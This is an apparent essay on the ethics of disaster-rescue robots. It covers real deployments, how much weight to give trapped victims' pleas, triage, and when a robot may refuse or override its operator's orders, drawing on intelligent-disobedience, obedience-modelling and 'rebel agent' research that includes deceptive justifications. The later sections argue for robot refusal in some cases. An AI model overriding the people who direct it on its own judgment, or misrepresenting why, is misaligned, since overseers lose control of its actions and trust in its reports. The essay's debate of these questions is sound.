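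The conflict between sealing the mine for safety and the chance of survivors is well documented. James Stuart-Black of the fire service testified that he had expected mass deaths from the start, but that police still had a duty to act on any "glimmer of hope," according to International Coal News. The commission did not fault police for refusing to seal the mine in those first days, but it criticized them for not preparing to do so while they still hoped for survivors.

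#### Robots in the tunnel

Because people could not enter the mine, the New Zealand Army provided robots and crews. On November 23, four days after the explosion, a robot carrying gas-testing equipment drove into the access tunnel. It failed after 550 metres, probably because of water. The next day, a second robot sent back pictures and sound until it failed at 800 metres. The crew then restored power to the first robot, which reached 1,050 metres before losing power again, and both robots stayed in the mine.

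The army had never planned to send its robots into a coal mine, and adapting them took considerable ingenuity. Water was one hazard, but a robot's batteries and motors could also endanger anyone still alive in a mine, where miners may not wear even a battery-powered watch.

The commission describes no dispute about sending the robots. Police required a risk assessment for all hazardous activities, and labour officials even signed an approval for a video camera to go down a hole, so the robots' approval probably went through Greymouth and Wellington, as other plans did. If so, the robots faced the same delays as the rescuers they stood in for.

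A third robot, from an Australian water company, went in on the night of November 25. By then a second explosion had ended hope of finding anyone else alive. The robot reached 1,570 metres, where it came to a loader that one of the two survivors had abandoned, and turned back after measuring normal air in the tunnel. The mine exploded again the following afternoon. That reading was weak evidence about conditions in the workings beyond the tunnel, and a commander who treated it as clearance to enter could have sent a team to its death.

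Better robots would almost certainly not have saved the 29 men, who probably died in the first explosion or soon after it. Faster decisions might matter more in another mine. The NZ Herald reported that the commission said the remote decision-making "could have impeded a rescue had one proved possible."

### La Guaira, 2026

A Carnegie Mellon team drove the snake robots itself in Venezuela after the June earthquakes, which killed more than 5,000 people and injured 16,740, according to *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026). It is unclear who requested the robots, who assigned the buildings and who could have called off a search.

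The team found no survivors. Relatives, like the woman who waited with Howie Choset, were close enough to plead with the operators, so someone may have asked the team to search a particular place first. Any conflict between such a request and the official plan is only an inference.

### Brooklyn, 2026

When a three-storey building collapsed in Flatbush, Brooklyn, in November 2026, Raymond Downey's sons Joseph and Charles, both FDNY chiefs, used the collapse plan their late father had written, according to FireRescue1's *Sons of famed FDNY chief lead Brooklyn collapse rescue* (2026). FireRescue1's *FDNY rescues woman trapped in fatal building collapse* (2026) reports that about 250 firefighters dug through the wreckage into the night.

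FireRescue1's *‘We’re not going to stop’* (2026) reports that police and fire rescuers heard a voice, got an alert from a search dog and then dug survivors out. A voice shows that somebody is alive and roughly where, so rescuers who have been covering a whole site can concentrate on one part of it. The dog's alert was useful as a second sign because sound can be hard to trace through rubble. Firehouse reports that the cries also kept rescuers digging.

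There is no sign that the cries conflicted with anyone's orders, since the commanders were looking for survivors and a voice helped them find some. The cries would have conflicted with orders if they had come from beneath a wall that engineers expected to fall, or if answering them had meant abandoning another victim. How much weight a plea deserves in such a case is a separate moral question.

The search ended when the FDNY declared its rescue work complete and turned the site over to the city's Department of Buildings, according to WNYC's *FDNY ends search at Brooklyn building collapse*. Six adults and two children had died.

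It is unclear whether robots took part. Accounts of the rescue credit voices, dogs and digging. The FDNY has robots, and in 2023 it sent a robot dog and drones into a collapsed parking garage in Lower Manhattan that was too unstable for people. In a television report reposted in Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage*, a chief said the robotics unit "happened to be nearby." Robots may have been less necessary in Flatbush because hundreds of rescuers could work on the rubble themselves.

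### Has a victim ever given a robot an instruction?

There appears to be no record of an operator rejecting an instruction that a victim gave to a deployed robot. The robots at the World Trade Center, Pike River and La Guaira found nobody alive. At Brooklyn, according to published accounts, human rescuers heard the cries. The documented conflicts are between officials, or between two tasks that could not both go ahead. It is still reasonable to infer that a victim's plea could conflict with a robot's orders.

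Two of the three robot models used on the World Trade Center rubble had two-way audio, so a survivor could have made a request through them. Murphy recommended two-way audio for every rescue robot so that rescuers could talk to survivors. But operators drove all the robots at the site remotely, so a survivor who spoke to one would have been speaking to the operator and the search team. If they had refused a request, it would have looked like any rescuer's decision to move on, and a log of the robot's movements might not have shown that anyone had asked.

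## How much weight should a trapped person's plea carry?

The operators of a teleoperated robot can weigh a survivor's plea as rescuers always have, but a robot that acts on its own, or has lost contact with its operators, needs a rule. "Do what the victim asks" and "ignore the victim" are both poor rules, mainly because a plea can be any of several things.

### Information, requests and decisions about one's own body

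Suppose a man trapped under a fallen ceiling calls to a robot, "Don't drag me, my back is broken, and get my son out first." He has described his condition, made a decision about his own body and asked the robot to rescue someone else first.

What a trapped man says about his back is evidence. It may be wrong, but it should change the robot's model of the situation and the incident commander's assessment, and sometimes that is enough to change the plan. If the order is to find survivors on the ground floor and he says his son is in the next room, searching that room carries out the order. Such evidence can also become outdated. In simulated drone searches, *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) found that contextual clues helped narrow the search area, but a clue fixed at the start was not enough when the victims kept moving.

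A trapped person's request, such as "Get my son out first," gives rescuers a reason to act and deserves an answer. But the trapped person cannot command the robot, because other people have an equal claim to its help. The robot should at least record the request and pass it on.

A trapped man who says "Don't drag me" is making a decision about his own body, the kind of decision over which he has the most authority. In most legal systems, an adult who understands the consequences may decline even life-saving treatment. Rescuers may generally assume that an unconscious person consents, but not someone who has just said no. A robot should therefore not drag a lucid man who objects, even if ordered to.

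This authority depends on whether he can understand his situation, which a head injury or lack of oxygen can prevent, and it weakens if he is blocking the only way out for others. It also lets him only refuse an action, not require one. The man in an earlier example who begged a robot to pull a slab off his legs consented to the risk, but his consent did not make the pull medically safe or oblige anyone to do it.

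### START triage and the person who is silent

Triage procedures rank people by their condition, however loudly they call. A widely used one is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, which a hospital and the fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed in the 1980s for scenes with many casualties and few medics. A responder spends a minute or less on each person and gives them one of four coloured tags:

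1. Ask everyone who can walk to go to a set place. They are "minor" (green) and can wait.
2. Check whether each remaining person is breathing. If not, reposition the head to open the airway. Someone who still does not breathe is dead or beyond help (black). Someone who starts breathing is "immediate" (red), as is anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute.
3. Check the circulation. If there is no pulse at the wrist, or a pressed fingernail takes more than two seconds to regain its colour, the person is red.
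4. Give a simple instruction, such as "squeeze my hand." Anyone who cannot follow it is red, and anyone who can is "delayed" (yellow).

A robot that heads for the loudest voice can reach the wrong person first. For example, a man may be shouting about his broken leg while a woman a few metres away sits slumped with her chin on her chest, silent and not breathing. The man takes 24 breaths a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the responder's hand, so his triage category is yellow (delayed). If the woman starts to breathe when someone tilts her head back, she is red (immediate), and without that help she would have died within minutes.

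A person who can call out has an open airway and, if their words make sense, a brain that is getting oxygen, but they may still be bleeding internally. Silence is harder to interpret, since a silent person may be dead, unconscious, deafened or out of earshot. A change from speech to silence is more informative. If someone answered at two o'clock but does not answer at three, their condition may well have become urgent.

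Most robots can do only part of START. They can call for anyone who can walk, count breaths if the chest is in a camera's view, and ask a person to raise a hand. Few could feel a pulse or safely tilt a head. A robot that cannot open an airway has no basis for tagging a motionless person black, because that tag requires trying to open the airway first. It should report "not breathing, airway not opened" so that the commander can decide whether anyone can get there in time.

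START also relies on the responder being able to reach people. Someone pinned by a beam fails the walking test whether or not they are badly hurt, so the procedure works less well in a collapsed building than at a roadside.

### What the woman near the stairwell is asking

In the stairwell case, the woman behind the fallen wall asks the robot to stay. This is a request rather than a decision about her own body, because nobody proposes to move or treat her. Rescuers also learn from her voice that she is alive, roughly where she is, and that she is breathing well enough to speak.

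The robot can find out more by talking to her. If she can tap twice on the wall when asked, she passes the last START check, and the microphone may pick up how fast she is breathing. Her circulation remains unknown. If her breathing is steady, she is provisionally yellow, but she becomes red if she starts to gasp or stops making sense.

The robot has little more charge than it needs to get back, and the gas is still rising. A minute or two of questions is a good use of that margin. The robot should ask where she is hurt, who is with her and whether she has heard anyone upstairs. If she says that a neighbour on the stairs stopped answering an hour ago, that would support the order to go on, even though her request conflicts with it.

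Staying longer would give her company, but the robot cannot move the wall. Human searchers would probably not stay either. Zhang (2022) writes in *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, that in urban search a rescue team usually comes to free the survivor while the search team is likely to continue searching. Her request therefore justifies stopping briefly, answering her clearly and sending the rescuers her exact location, but not staying past the gas limit. If the robot carries a spare radio, leaving it within earshot might give her much of what she wants.

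### Should pleas be able to redirect a robot?

The first reason to let a robot act on a trapped person's plea is that the person may know things a commander outside does not, such as who was in the building, which door was locked and where the tapping is coming from. Sceptics can reply that the robot need only pass this on and let the commander decide, but that works only while the robot's link to the commander holds. Once the link breaks, the information cannot reach the commander and is wasted unless the robot can act on it.

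Consent is another reason to listen to a trapped person, but a limited one. The right to refuse to be dragged does not include a right to send the robot somewhere else.

Distress is harder to dismiss as a reason for the robot to stay. A person who watches a robot turn away may panic, or try to dig and bring down more rubble. A lamp, a radio or a few honest sentences can relieve some of this distress with fewer drawbacks than keeping the robot there. Sometimes they will not be enough, and the commander should then count the distress as a harm of leaving and weigh it with the others.

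The main objection to giving a plea much weight is that people nobody has found cannot plead, and time spent responding to one person is taken from the search for them. But a person already found is certain to be there, and the others may not be. In *PA-SaR*, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that searched for victims and guided them to exits, and found that more exploration did not necessarily lead to more rescues. Robots that adapted their guidance to the victim also brought out more people than robots that led continuously, though no fall in deaths was detected. In their design, some robots keep exploring while others guide the people already found, but a team with only one robot cannot divide the work this way.

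The risk that a trapped person is confused is a weaker reason to discount their plea. Smoke, blood loss and fear make people unreliable, but emergency services deal with frightened callers every day and check what they say with simple questions. A robot can do the same, and can report any answer it cannot check as unconfirmed.

When several people call at once, a robot that uses pleas to decide whom to help first will tend to favour the nearest, the loudest and those whose speech its software understands. A child, a deaf man or someone speaking another language could wait longer for reasons unrelated to need. Asking everyone the same few questions would help, as long as the robot can also accept taps or gestures as answers.

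On balance, a trapped person's plea should be able to redirect a robot if it contains information relevant to the robot's task. If the plea contains only a request, the robot should stop briefly and report it. The robot should not touch a lucid person who objects. Asking for help should not by itself move anyone up the rescue queue.

### The drone that searches near its base

A search plan can favour some victims over others even if nobody makes a plea. Brandão (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, imagines a drone looking for earthquake victims in Oxford, England. It starts from a base in the city centre, must return there to recharge, and uses census data to look where most people live. A thorough search around the base finds many people, but most are young and healthy because the centre is full of students. Older residents are more spread out and live further from the centre. Brandão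 notes that this efficient route violates an accepted principle of disaster medicine, which is to attend first to those most at risk.

Brandão then computed a range of routes and scored each on how many people the drone would find and how far their mix of ages differed from the whole city's. The drone would find fewer people on routes with a fairer mix of ages, and no route matched the city exactly. He proposes showing decision-makers this trade-off so that they can choose openly how to balance the two.

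Some definitions of fairness backfired. A drone required to find equal numbers of men and women could find fewer of both than one required to match the city's actual ratio of men to women.

The example is a simulation on a census map, with no collapsed buildings or injuries. Matching the city's ages also falls short of putting those most at risk first, which would mean finding more than a proportional share of older people. Still, a robot guided by voices would probably have a similar bias, towards people near its route who are strong enough to shout.

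### What rescue workers think

In *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues held several workshops to find out which values matter to people involved in robot-assisted rescue and where those values conflict. One concern was that a medic who can reach a patient only through a robot may find it harder to carry out triage or to give advice and comfort. Harbers and colleagues also argue that meeting a robot can shock someone wounded and trapped, especially with no human nearby. People who overestimate what a robot can do may also form false hopes about whom it can save.

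The public may object less to robots helping with triage. Most respondents to a nationwide online survey were open to the idea, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Evaluation of contact-free interaction model* (2021). But the survey was part of research on hospital robots during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a patient in an emergency department can usually see a nurse, while a trapped person may not be able to see anyone.

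Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx later asked fire-service staff about AI more broadly. *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* reports on three focus groups with 11 people, including firefighters, dispatchers and incident commanders. The participants worried that they would depend on the technology and lose control of decisions, and that experience and context would count for less. None of them mentioned a way AI would increase anyone's autonomy.

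Mioch and colleagues list autonomy among the affected values for commanders, firefighters and dispatchers, but not for citizens, for whom they list privacy, well-being and trust. Neither of their scenarios, a tank fire and a chemical spill, involved a trapped person, which may explain the gap. Even so, a designer who relied on that list could easily forget that a victim may say no.

The robot in Zhang's thesis chooses whom to rescue without considering anything victims say. Before the mission, the rescue team leader ranks five characteristics of victims: gender, age, vital signs, difficulty of rescue and distance. The leader also chooses a direction for each, such as older or younger people first. The robot picks the person who comes first on the top characteristic and uses the next one only to break a tie. If the leader puts distance first, the robot will pass over a dying person to collect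 a healthier one who is nearer. Unlike Zhang's system, START uses neither gender nor age.

Zhang tested the design on one part-time firefighter from the Netherlands. The firefighter thought that setting priorities in advance could save time if done accurately, and he considered injury and difficulty of rescue important. He objected to using distance because a short route may be full of obstacles, so Zhang revised the characteristics. One person's comments cannot show which victims firefighters in general would put first.

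### How a robot should approach and speak

Researchers began studying how people react to rescue robots long before any robot was known to have encountered a survivor. Fincannon, Barnes and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence of the need for social intelligence in rescue robots*, analysed about an hour of silent video from a confined-space training exercise in Virginia. Team members responded socially to the robot, though nobody had designed it for that. They were trained rescuers, and victims may react differently.

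Cindy Bethel and Robin Murphy tested people in conditions closer to a victim's, putting 128 volunteers in a dark, cramped mock disaster site and recording their bodily responses as well as what they said. People were calmer with robots that expressed concern through movement, posture, light and sound than with robots that did not. The researchers' recommendations include smooth acceleration, blue lighting and adjusting the robot's behaviour to how close it is. Volunteers judged later robots by the first one they met, so a robot that lurches out of the dark may make things harder for the next one.

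Freeing a trapped person can take hours, which also raises the question of how to keep them company. Since 2007, Murphy's centre and Stanford University have worked on Survivor Buddy, a robot head with a screen, speakers and microphones. After rescuers found the trapped Chilean miners alive in 2010, CRASAR's *Chile Mine Disaster, Trapped Victims, and Survivor Buddy* described the aim as a head that "wasn't creepy."

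Groom, Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Responses to Robot Social Roles and Social Role Framing*, tested how such a robot should present itself. They had 84 American students watch a news report about a tornado, imagine being trapped, and use an online simulation of Survivor Buddy. A human controller spoke to some students through the robot, while for others the robot spoke for itself, either relaying the controller's messages like a dispatcher or presenting the information as its own.

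Students were least afraid when the robot presented the information as its own, with an average fear score of 3.9 out of 10, compared with 5.5 when a human spoke through it. But they felt least isolated when the human spoke, at 6.5 compared with 7.5. Groom and colleagues suggest choosing the role to suit the need. If the woman near the stairwell is asking for company, the isolation scores support having a human speak to her through the robot, though the responses of students at their own computers are a poor guide to how someone buried would feel.

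Explaining the robot's role beforehand also increased trust. Students who heard an explanation followed an average of 3.6 of the robot's six recommendations, compared with 3.1 for the rest. The recommendations were about which video to watch, so the result is weak evidence about whether a victim would keep still when told to. A rescue robot could still begin by explaining what it is and who can hear the conversation.

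More recent work uses physical robots. In *Analyzing Human Perceptions of a MEDEVAC Robot in a Simulated Evacuation Scenario* (2024), one volunteer played a casualty and another a bystander while a robot drove an 11-metre route, autonomously at one of two speeds or by teleoperation. Like the earlier experiments, this one varied the robot's behaviour. An experiment on pleas would also need to vary what the victim asks for and whether the robot agrees.

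### May a robot promise to return?

When a robot has to leave a trapped person, neither it nor its operator controls whether it returns. The commander may send it elsewhere, gas levels may rise, or the battery may fail. Designers will still be tempted to have it say "I'll be back," because the promise might calm the person and human rescuers often say something similar.

False hope can also do practical harm. Someone who expects the robot in an hour may use up their water or phone battery, or stop tapping on a pipe. In Groom and colleagues' simulation, the robot told every student that rescuers were on their way. The students who had heard the robot's role explained were more confident of rescue, but that confidence helps a victim only if rescuers are coming.

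A rescuer who promises to come back at least has to argue for it with the commander, but a recorded promise played by a robot commits nobody. If anyone makes the promise, it should be the operator or the commander, speaking through the robot and giving their name. The team should then log the promise as a task.

Without a link, the robot can still truthfully tell the woman that the gas is forcing it to leave, that it has recorded where she is and that it will send her location as soon as it has a signal. Engineers can build the robot to keep that last promise in most cases. The robot should not say that rescuers know where she is until someone has confirmed the message.

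## When should a robot refuse its operator's order?

A robot should refuse an order to drag a lucid man against his wishes, but few orders are so clearly wrong. More often, the robot has a sensor reading or a rule that counts against the order, while the operator may know something that explains the order. In these cases, how the robot objects matters a great deal.

### Responses short of obedience

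Suppose the operator in the stairwell case orders the robot further down the corridor. If rubble blocks the way, the robot cannot go, and reporting this is not a refusal. If the way is clear but the gas has risen to 9 percent, one point below the limit, the robot can show the operator the reading and ask for confirmation. It can delay, such as by waiting ten seconds for a second reading. It can propose an alternative, such as viewing the stairwell from where it is with a zoom camera. If the gas reaches 10 percent, the robot can refuse outright and turn back, as the protocol requires, even though it could still drive on.

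Questioning an order takes the robot a few seconds and leaves the decision with the operator. A delay can become a refusal that nobody chose, because the robot has only three percentage points of charge to spare and a long enough pause makes the order impossible to carry out. The robot should therefore announce any delay and its expected length. It should also never report a refusal as an inability. If the screen shows "path blocked" when the software has judged the path too dangerous, the operator will look for another route into the same gas.

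### The guide dog at the kerb

Guide dogs are the usual model for a useful refusal. At a kerb, a blind handler listens to the traffic and gives the command "forward" when cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that are turning or running a red light. If it is not safe to cross, the dog disobeys until it is. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a page from the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, calls this intelligent disobedience.

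*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes five steps that would let a machine object to or override a command. The robot needs standing goals, such as keeping its handler safe. It works out what the person wants now, infers how they plan to get it, and checks that plan against both sets of goals. If it finds a conflict, it mediates by suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command. Inferring the plan allows the robot to object early. For example, a guide robot might recognise that the next turn is safe but the route ends at a crossing its handler cannot use. It could then suggest another street while one is still available.

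The comparison between guide dogs and rescue robots is limited. A guide dog that stops for a car that isn't coming delays its handler on the pavement for a few seconds, but someone could die if a robot stops by mistake in a burning building. The robot may also be unsafe standing still.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the handler and the dog as players in a mathematical game. A leader proposes actions, and a follower obeys or disobeys. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the other actions are harmful. The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one if harmed. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action, and loses one for blocking a harmless action or letting a harmful one through. If there is a safe path to the goal, they reach the goal when both play optimally, even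 though the follower can block any action and gains nothing for getting there.

If there is no safe path, the leader and follower are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another such situation. The leader can keep proposing harmful actions while the follower keeps blocking them and collecting points. In the game this can continue forever without harm or progress, because the surroundings never change. At a disaster site the battery drains and the victim gets worse, so a robot that has refused several orders in a row should prompt the operator to reconsider the plan. The game also assumes that the follower never misjudges harm, which isn't true of any real robot.

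### Grounds for refusal and who can override it

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) groups the reasons for non-compliance under feasibility, safety, norms and efficiency, and proposes which refusals a user should be able to override. The disaster examples below are invented.

| Ground for refusal | Example at a disaster site | Can the user override it? |
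|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | A beam blocks the corridor | No |
| Unsafe for the user | The robot would hit the operator, who is standing next to it | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | Pulling out a slab could bring a wall down on a victim | No |
| Unsafe for the robot | Heat would destroy its electronics | In an emergency |
| Illegal, unethical or antisocial | A drone would break a height limit | Yes |
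| Inefficient | Another robot is about to search that room | In an emergency |

The robot has to justify its refusal. The user can override it by proving that they have the authority and accepting liability for the consequences. If the objection is legal or ethical, the robot and user must first debate it in a structured dialogue. Slavkovik and colleagues assume a chain of command that makes such overrides possible, and a disaster site already has one. An agency could let operators override minor objections but allow only the incident commander to override serious ones.

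The scheme works less well for safety. An operator at a console is usually out of danger, so most of a rescue robot's safety objections would concern victims, bystanders or rescue crews, and under the scheme nobody could override them. Slavkovik and colleagues defend this because these people have not agreed to the risk. But a trapped person is in danger whatever the robot does, and lifting a beam may be both the riskiest option and the only one that can save them. Slavkovik and colleagues also accept that the robot may be wrong. It would be better to let the incident commander override the objection after hearing it, ideally with the safety officer's agreement. A commander has no right, however, to overrule a lucid person's refusal to be moved.

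Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a simple version of such checks into a working robot. Before accepting an order, a robot should establish:

1. whether it knows how to do the task
2. whether it is physically able to
3. whether it can do it now, given its other goals
4. whether its social role obliges it to obey this person
5. whether obeying would violate a norm

The fourth check would let a rescue robot distinguish its operator from a bystander. Briggs and Scheutz also reserve some goals for an administrator, so an ordinary supervisor cannot order the robot to pursue them. A rescue agency could protect the gas limit the same way.

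In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood facing the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it declined because there was "no support ahead." The person repeated the command, and the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked at the next command. The refusal had prompted the person to supply missing information, though the robot could not verify the promise. A rescue robot that hears "we've ventilated the corridor" should take a new gas reading before it drops its objection. Briggs, Williams and colleagues later argued in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* (2021) that the wording of a refusal also matters.

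Under the general rule Scheutz gives in Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, a robot may refuse an action that could possibly cause harm, but it does not have to. This rule is too permissive for rescue work because almost any movement through rubble could possibly cause harm, so the robot could refuse nearly everything.

Wildland firefighters in the United States already have a procedure for turning down an assignment, set out in the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Refusing Risk*. They can refuse because of unsafe conditions, unsafe work practices, defective equipment or a lack of qualifications. The firefighter must look for a safe alternative and tell the supervisor directly, and the supervisor notifies the safety officer. If the supervisor then asks another crew, that crew must be told that someone has already refused the job, and why. The pocket guide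 *IRPG 2025* (2025) contains the same steps, and both documents note that a refusal does not stop the operation.

A robot that refuses an order could report the reading behind its refusal, propose an alternative and alert the safety officer. Its objection would stay attached to the task, because otherwise the team might send a second robot, or a person, into a hazard that the first robot had already detected.

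### How often a refusal would be a mistake

A hypothetical example shows why a robot should not refuse every order that looks harmful. Suppose 2 percent of orders are harmful, and a detector flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of sound orders. Out of 1,000 orders, it would flag 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. If the robot refused all 67 flagged orders, only 18 of them, or about 27 percent, would be harmful.

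Let H be the harm from obeying a harmful order and S the harm from refusing a sound one. Refusing all the flagged orders prevents 18H of harm but causes 49S, so it is worthwhile only if H is more than 49/18, or about 2.7, times S. H is probably far above that threshold if the order might crush a victim. But refusing is the worse mistake if the order might scratch a camera while someone is bleeding in the next room.

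Asking the operator first is often better than obeying or refusing. The table shows the total penalty for 1,000 orders if refusing a sound order carries a penalty of 1 and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1. We assume that the operator never cancels a sound order after a question.

| Policy | H = 2 | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every order | 40 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Refuse every flagged order | 53 | 69 | 249 |
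| Ask about flagged orders; operator always answers correctly | 10.7 | 26.7 | 206.7 |
| Ask about flagged orders; operator wrongly insists on one harmful order | 12.7 | 36.7 | 306.7 |

When H is 2, refusing is worse than obeying every order, but asking is still worthwhile. When H is 10, asking is better than refusing unless the operator wrongly insists on five or more of the 18 harmful orders. When H is 100, even one such mistake makes refusing better. For the gravest harms, then, the robot should keep refusing until a second person has looked at the evidence.

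Questions also tire operators. Nearly three quarters of the questions in this example would be about sound orders, and an operator who keeps answering "yes, continue" may stop reading them. Mirsky notes that frequent or badly timed interruptions can be intrusive. Engineers can reduce the problem by improving the detector or by having the robot ask only when the possible harm is serious.

A searcher who objects to an order also has to persuade someone who cannot see what the searcher sees. Mott and Williams interviewed three search-dog handlers in the American mountains for *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*. One of them, "Paul", radioed at about two in the morning that he was "98% confident" his dog was following the missing person towards the continental divide. The commanders did not believe him and ordered him back for safety reasons. The person had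 gone that way, and died before anyone found them.

This is one man's account. The commanders had to consider the searchers' lives, and nobody knows whether continuing would have saved the person. Paul also complained that it was hard to explain a dog's abilities over a radio with little airtime. A robot has an advantage if it can send the gas reading or picture that its objection is based on.

When the link is lost, the robot can't consult its operator and has to act on its own judgement. Its last order also becomes more likely to be out of date. Suppose conditions have changed enough that 10 percent of such orders are now harmful. Out of 1,000 orders, the same detector would flag 90 harmful ones and 45 sound ones. Two thirds of its warnings would be correct, and refusing would be the better choice as long as H was more than half of S. A robot that is out of contact should therefore refuse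 more readily than one that can ask. It should also favour actions it can reverse. For example, if the gas and the battery allow it, the robot can wait at a doorway while it tries to reconnect, and still obey or refuse the order later.

### When the robot thinks it knows what people want

A robot may have reason to disobey when its gas sensor gives it information that its operator lacks. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study another possible reason, which is that people sometimes give orders that do not serve their own aims. In their model, the human and the robot want the same outcome. The value of an action is θ·φ, where φ lists the action's features and θ lists the weight the human puts on each. Only the human knows θ. The human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or chooses another, using the orders so far to estimate θ.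 The probability that the human orders an action is proportional to exp(value/β), so the human is more likely to order better actions, but a larger β makes the orders more random.

An operator might steer the robot around a weak floor 20 times and then order it straight across. The earlier orders are evidence that she wants to avoid the floor, so the latest may be a slip.

Milli and colleagues call the robot's gain from using its own judgement its "autonomy advantage", which is the expected value of its action minus that of the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. They prove that if a robot has a correct model and makes the best use of what it has learned, its average advantage is never negative, and is positive unless the human's orders are always the best ones. When the human makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more but takes longer to learn, because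 the orders are less reliable evidence.

The gain from refusing an order can turn into a loss if the robot's model leaves out something people care about. Suppose the operator orders the robot to wait in an empty room. The robot's model covers only searching, so the robot gives 3 points to going on and none to waiting, and it keeps searching. But it gets in the way of a crew bringing timber down the corridor to prop up a ceiling, which loses 5 points. Its autonomy advantage is 3 − 5 = −2, so it would have done better to obey.

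Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model can account for each order individually. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience for now.

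That advice applies even more strongly to rescue robots. The proofs assume that each decision is independent of the next, but one wrong turn at a disaster site can end the mission. A short mission also gives the robot few orders to learn from. And the order to cross the weak floor may not be a mistake, because a crew may have propped the floor up an hour ago. A robot therefore has better grounds to refuse when it has measured a danger than when it has inferred that the operator wants something else.

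### Who answers for the result

A robot cannot pay damages or testify at an inquiry, so people have to answer for what it does. If it obeys a bad order, the person who gave the order is the obvious person to hold responsible. But the manufacturer may be at fault if the robot measured the danger and did not display it, and the agency may be at fault if it switched off the warning. Many legal systems protect professional and volunteer rescuers from liability when they do their duties reasonably and in good faith. This would probably cover an operator who made a reasonable mistake under pressure. A company that sold a faulty gas detector is less likely to be protected and could face an ordinary product liability claim.

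If the robot refuses a good order, it is harder to say who is responsible, because nobody at the site chose the refusal. In the example above, the manufacturer could have predicted 49 false alarms in every 1,000 orders, and the agency accepted that rate when it put the robot into service, so both should answer for the refusal. An operator who could have overridden it, and had good reason to, also bears some responsibility.

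Slavkovik and colleagues propose making the user accept liability for an override. In a rescue, this could lead operators to accept refusals they believe are wrong, because they would take on a legal risk by overriding the robot but little or none by going along with it. It would be better to log the operator's name and reason, along with the robot's warning, and then judge the override like any other decision in the field. Operators could then show that they had acted reasonably if they weighed the warning before going ahead, but would find that difficult if they had ignored it.

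### The case for strict obedience

A strictly obedient robot can still report every danger it detects, ask the operator to confirm the order, and then do whatever the operator decides. This keeps most of the benefits of asking, and the robot carries out an order it has objected to only when a person has heard the objection and still wants to proceed.

Commanders usually know more than the robot about what its sensors do not cover, such as which floors crews have propped up, which tanks are empty and who is about to come through a wall. Engineers cannot put all of this into the robot's model, and Milli and colleagues' results show how badly a robot can perform when its model has gaps. Harmful orders may also be rare, and if so, most warnings from even a fairly good detector of such orders will be false alarms.

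Other people plan around the orders a robot receives. At the World Trade Center, one search had to finish within 20 minutes because the cranes were about to restart. If a robot stays in a void after its operator has ordered it out, the crane driver may not know, and rescuers may be expecting it somewhere else. A robot that obeys predictably may therefore be safer to work around than a smarter one that sometimes ignores good orders, even if the predictable robot sometimes follows a bad one. Mott and Williams conclude from their interviews that searchers must be able to override a robot or take control of it easily.

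The ability to refuse orders can also be a security weakness. Mirsky warns that people could get around a system's safeguards by exploiting its capacity to disobey. Someone who knew what a rescue robot treats as dangerous could stop it by faking a sensor signal.

These arguments are strong enough to decide most cases. While the link works and there is time for an answer, a robot should warn, ask and then obey. But some harms happen too fast for the robot to ask first. If the camera shows a hand in front of its tracks, the robot should stop and then ask, because a false alarm wastes only a second or two. Strict obedience is also wrong when the operator has no right to give the order, as with the man who does not want to be dragged. And once the link is lost, a strictly obedient robot would be following an order based on conditions that may no longer exist.

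The gas limit in the stairwell is different, because a robot that turns back against its operator's order is still following instructions. The people who set the protocol had already decided that robots withdraw at 10 percent, and they have more authority than the operator. Only someone with authority over the limit should be able to lift it.

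## Should a robot leave its assigned victim to help another?

A safe, lawful order can look wrong once the robot is under way. Suppose the commander sends a robot to reach John, and on the way it comes across Sheila, whom nobody had reported. The robot has none of the usual grounds for refusing the order, but either victim may die if it helps the other first. It could use triage to choose between them if it knew how badly each was hurt, but it may know little more than where they are.

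*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compared five rules for this choice in a simulated rescue. According to *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), Coman and Muñoz-Avila coined the term "rebel agent" in 2014 for computer game characters that weigh a player's commands against their own motivations, such as a "good" character that might refuse to steal. *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) broadened the term to any AI agent that can object to or reject the goals and plans others assign to it, or challenge how others behave. It counts everything from reluctance to outright refusal as rebellion, and assumes that the agent explains itself and negotiates where it can. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) also discussed agents that justify a rebellion with their own account of events, whether sincere or deceptive. At a disaster site the account must be sincere, because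 the commander will use it to plan.

### Five robots on a grid

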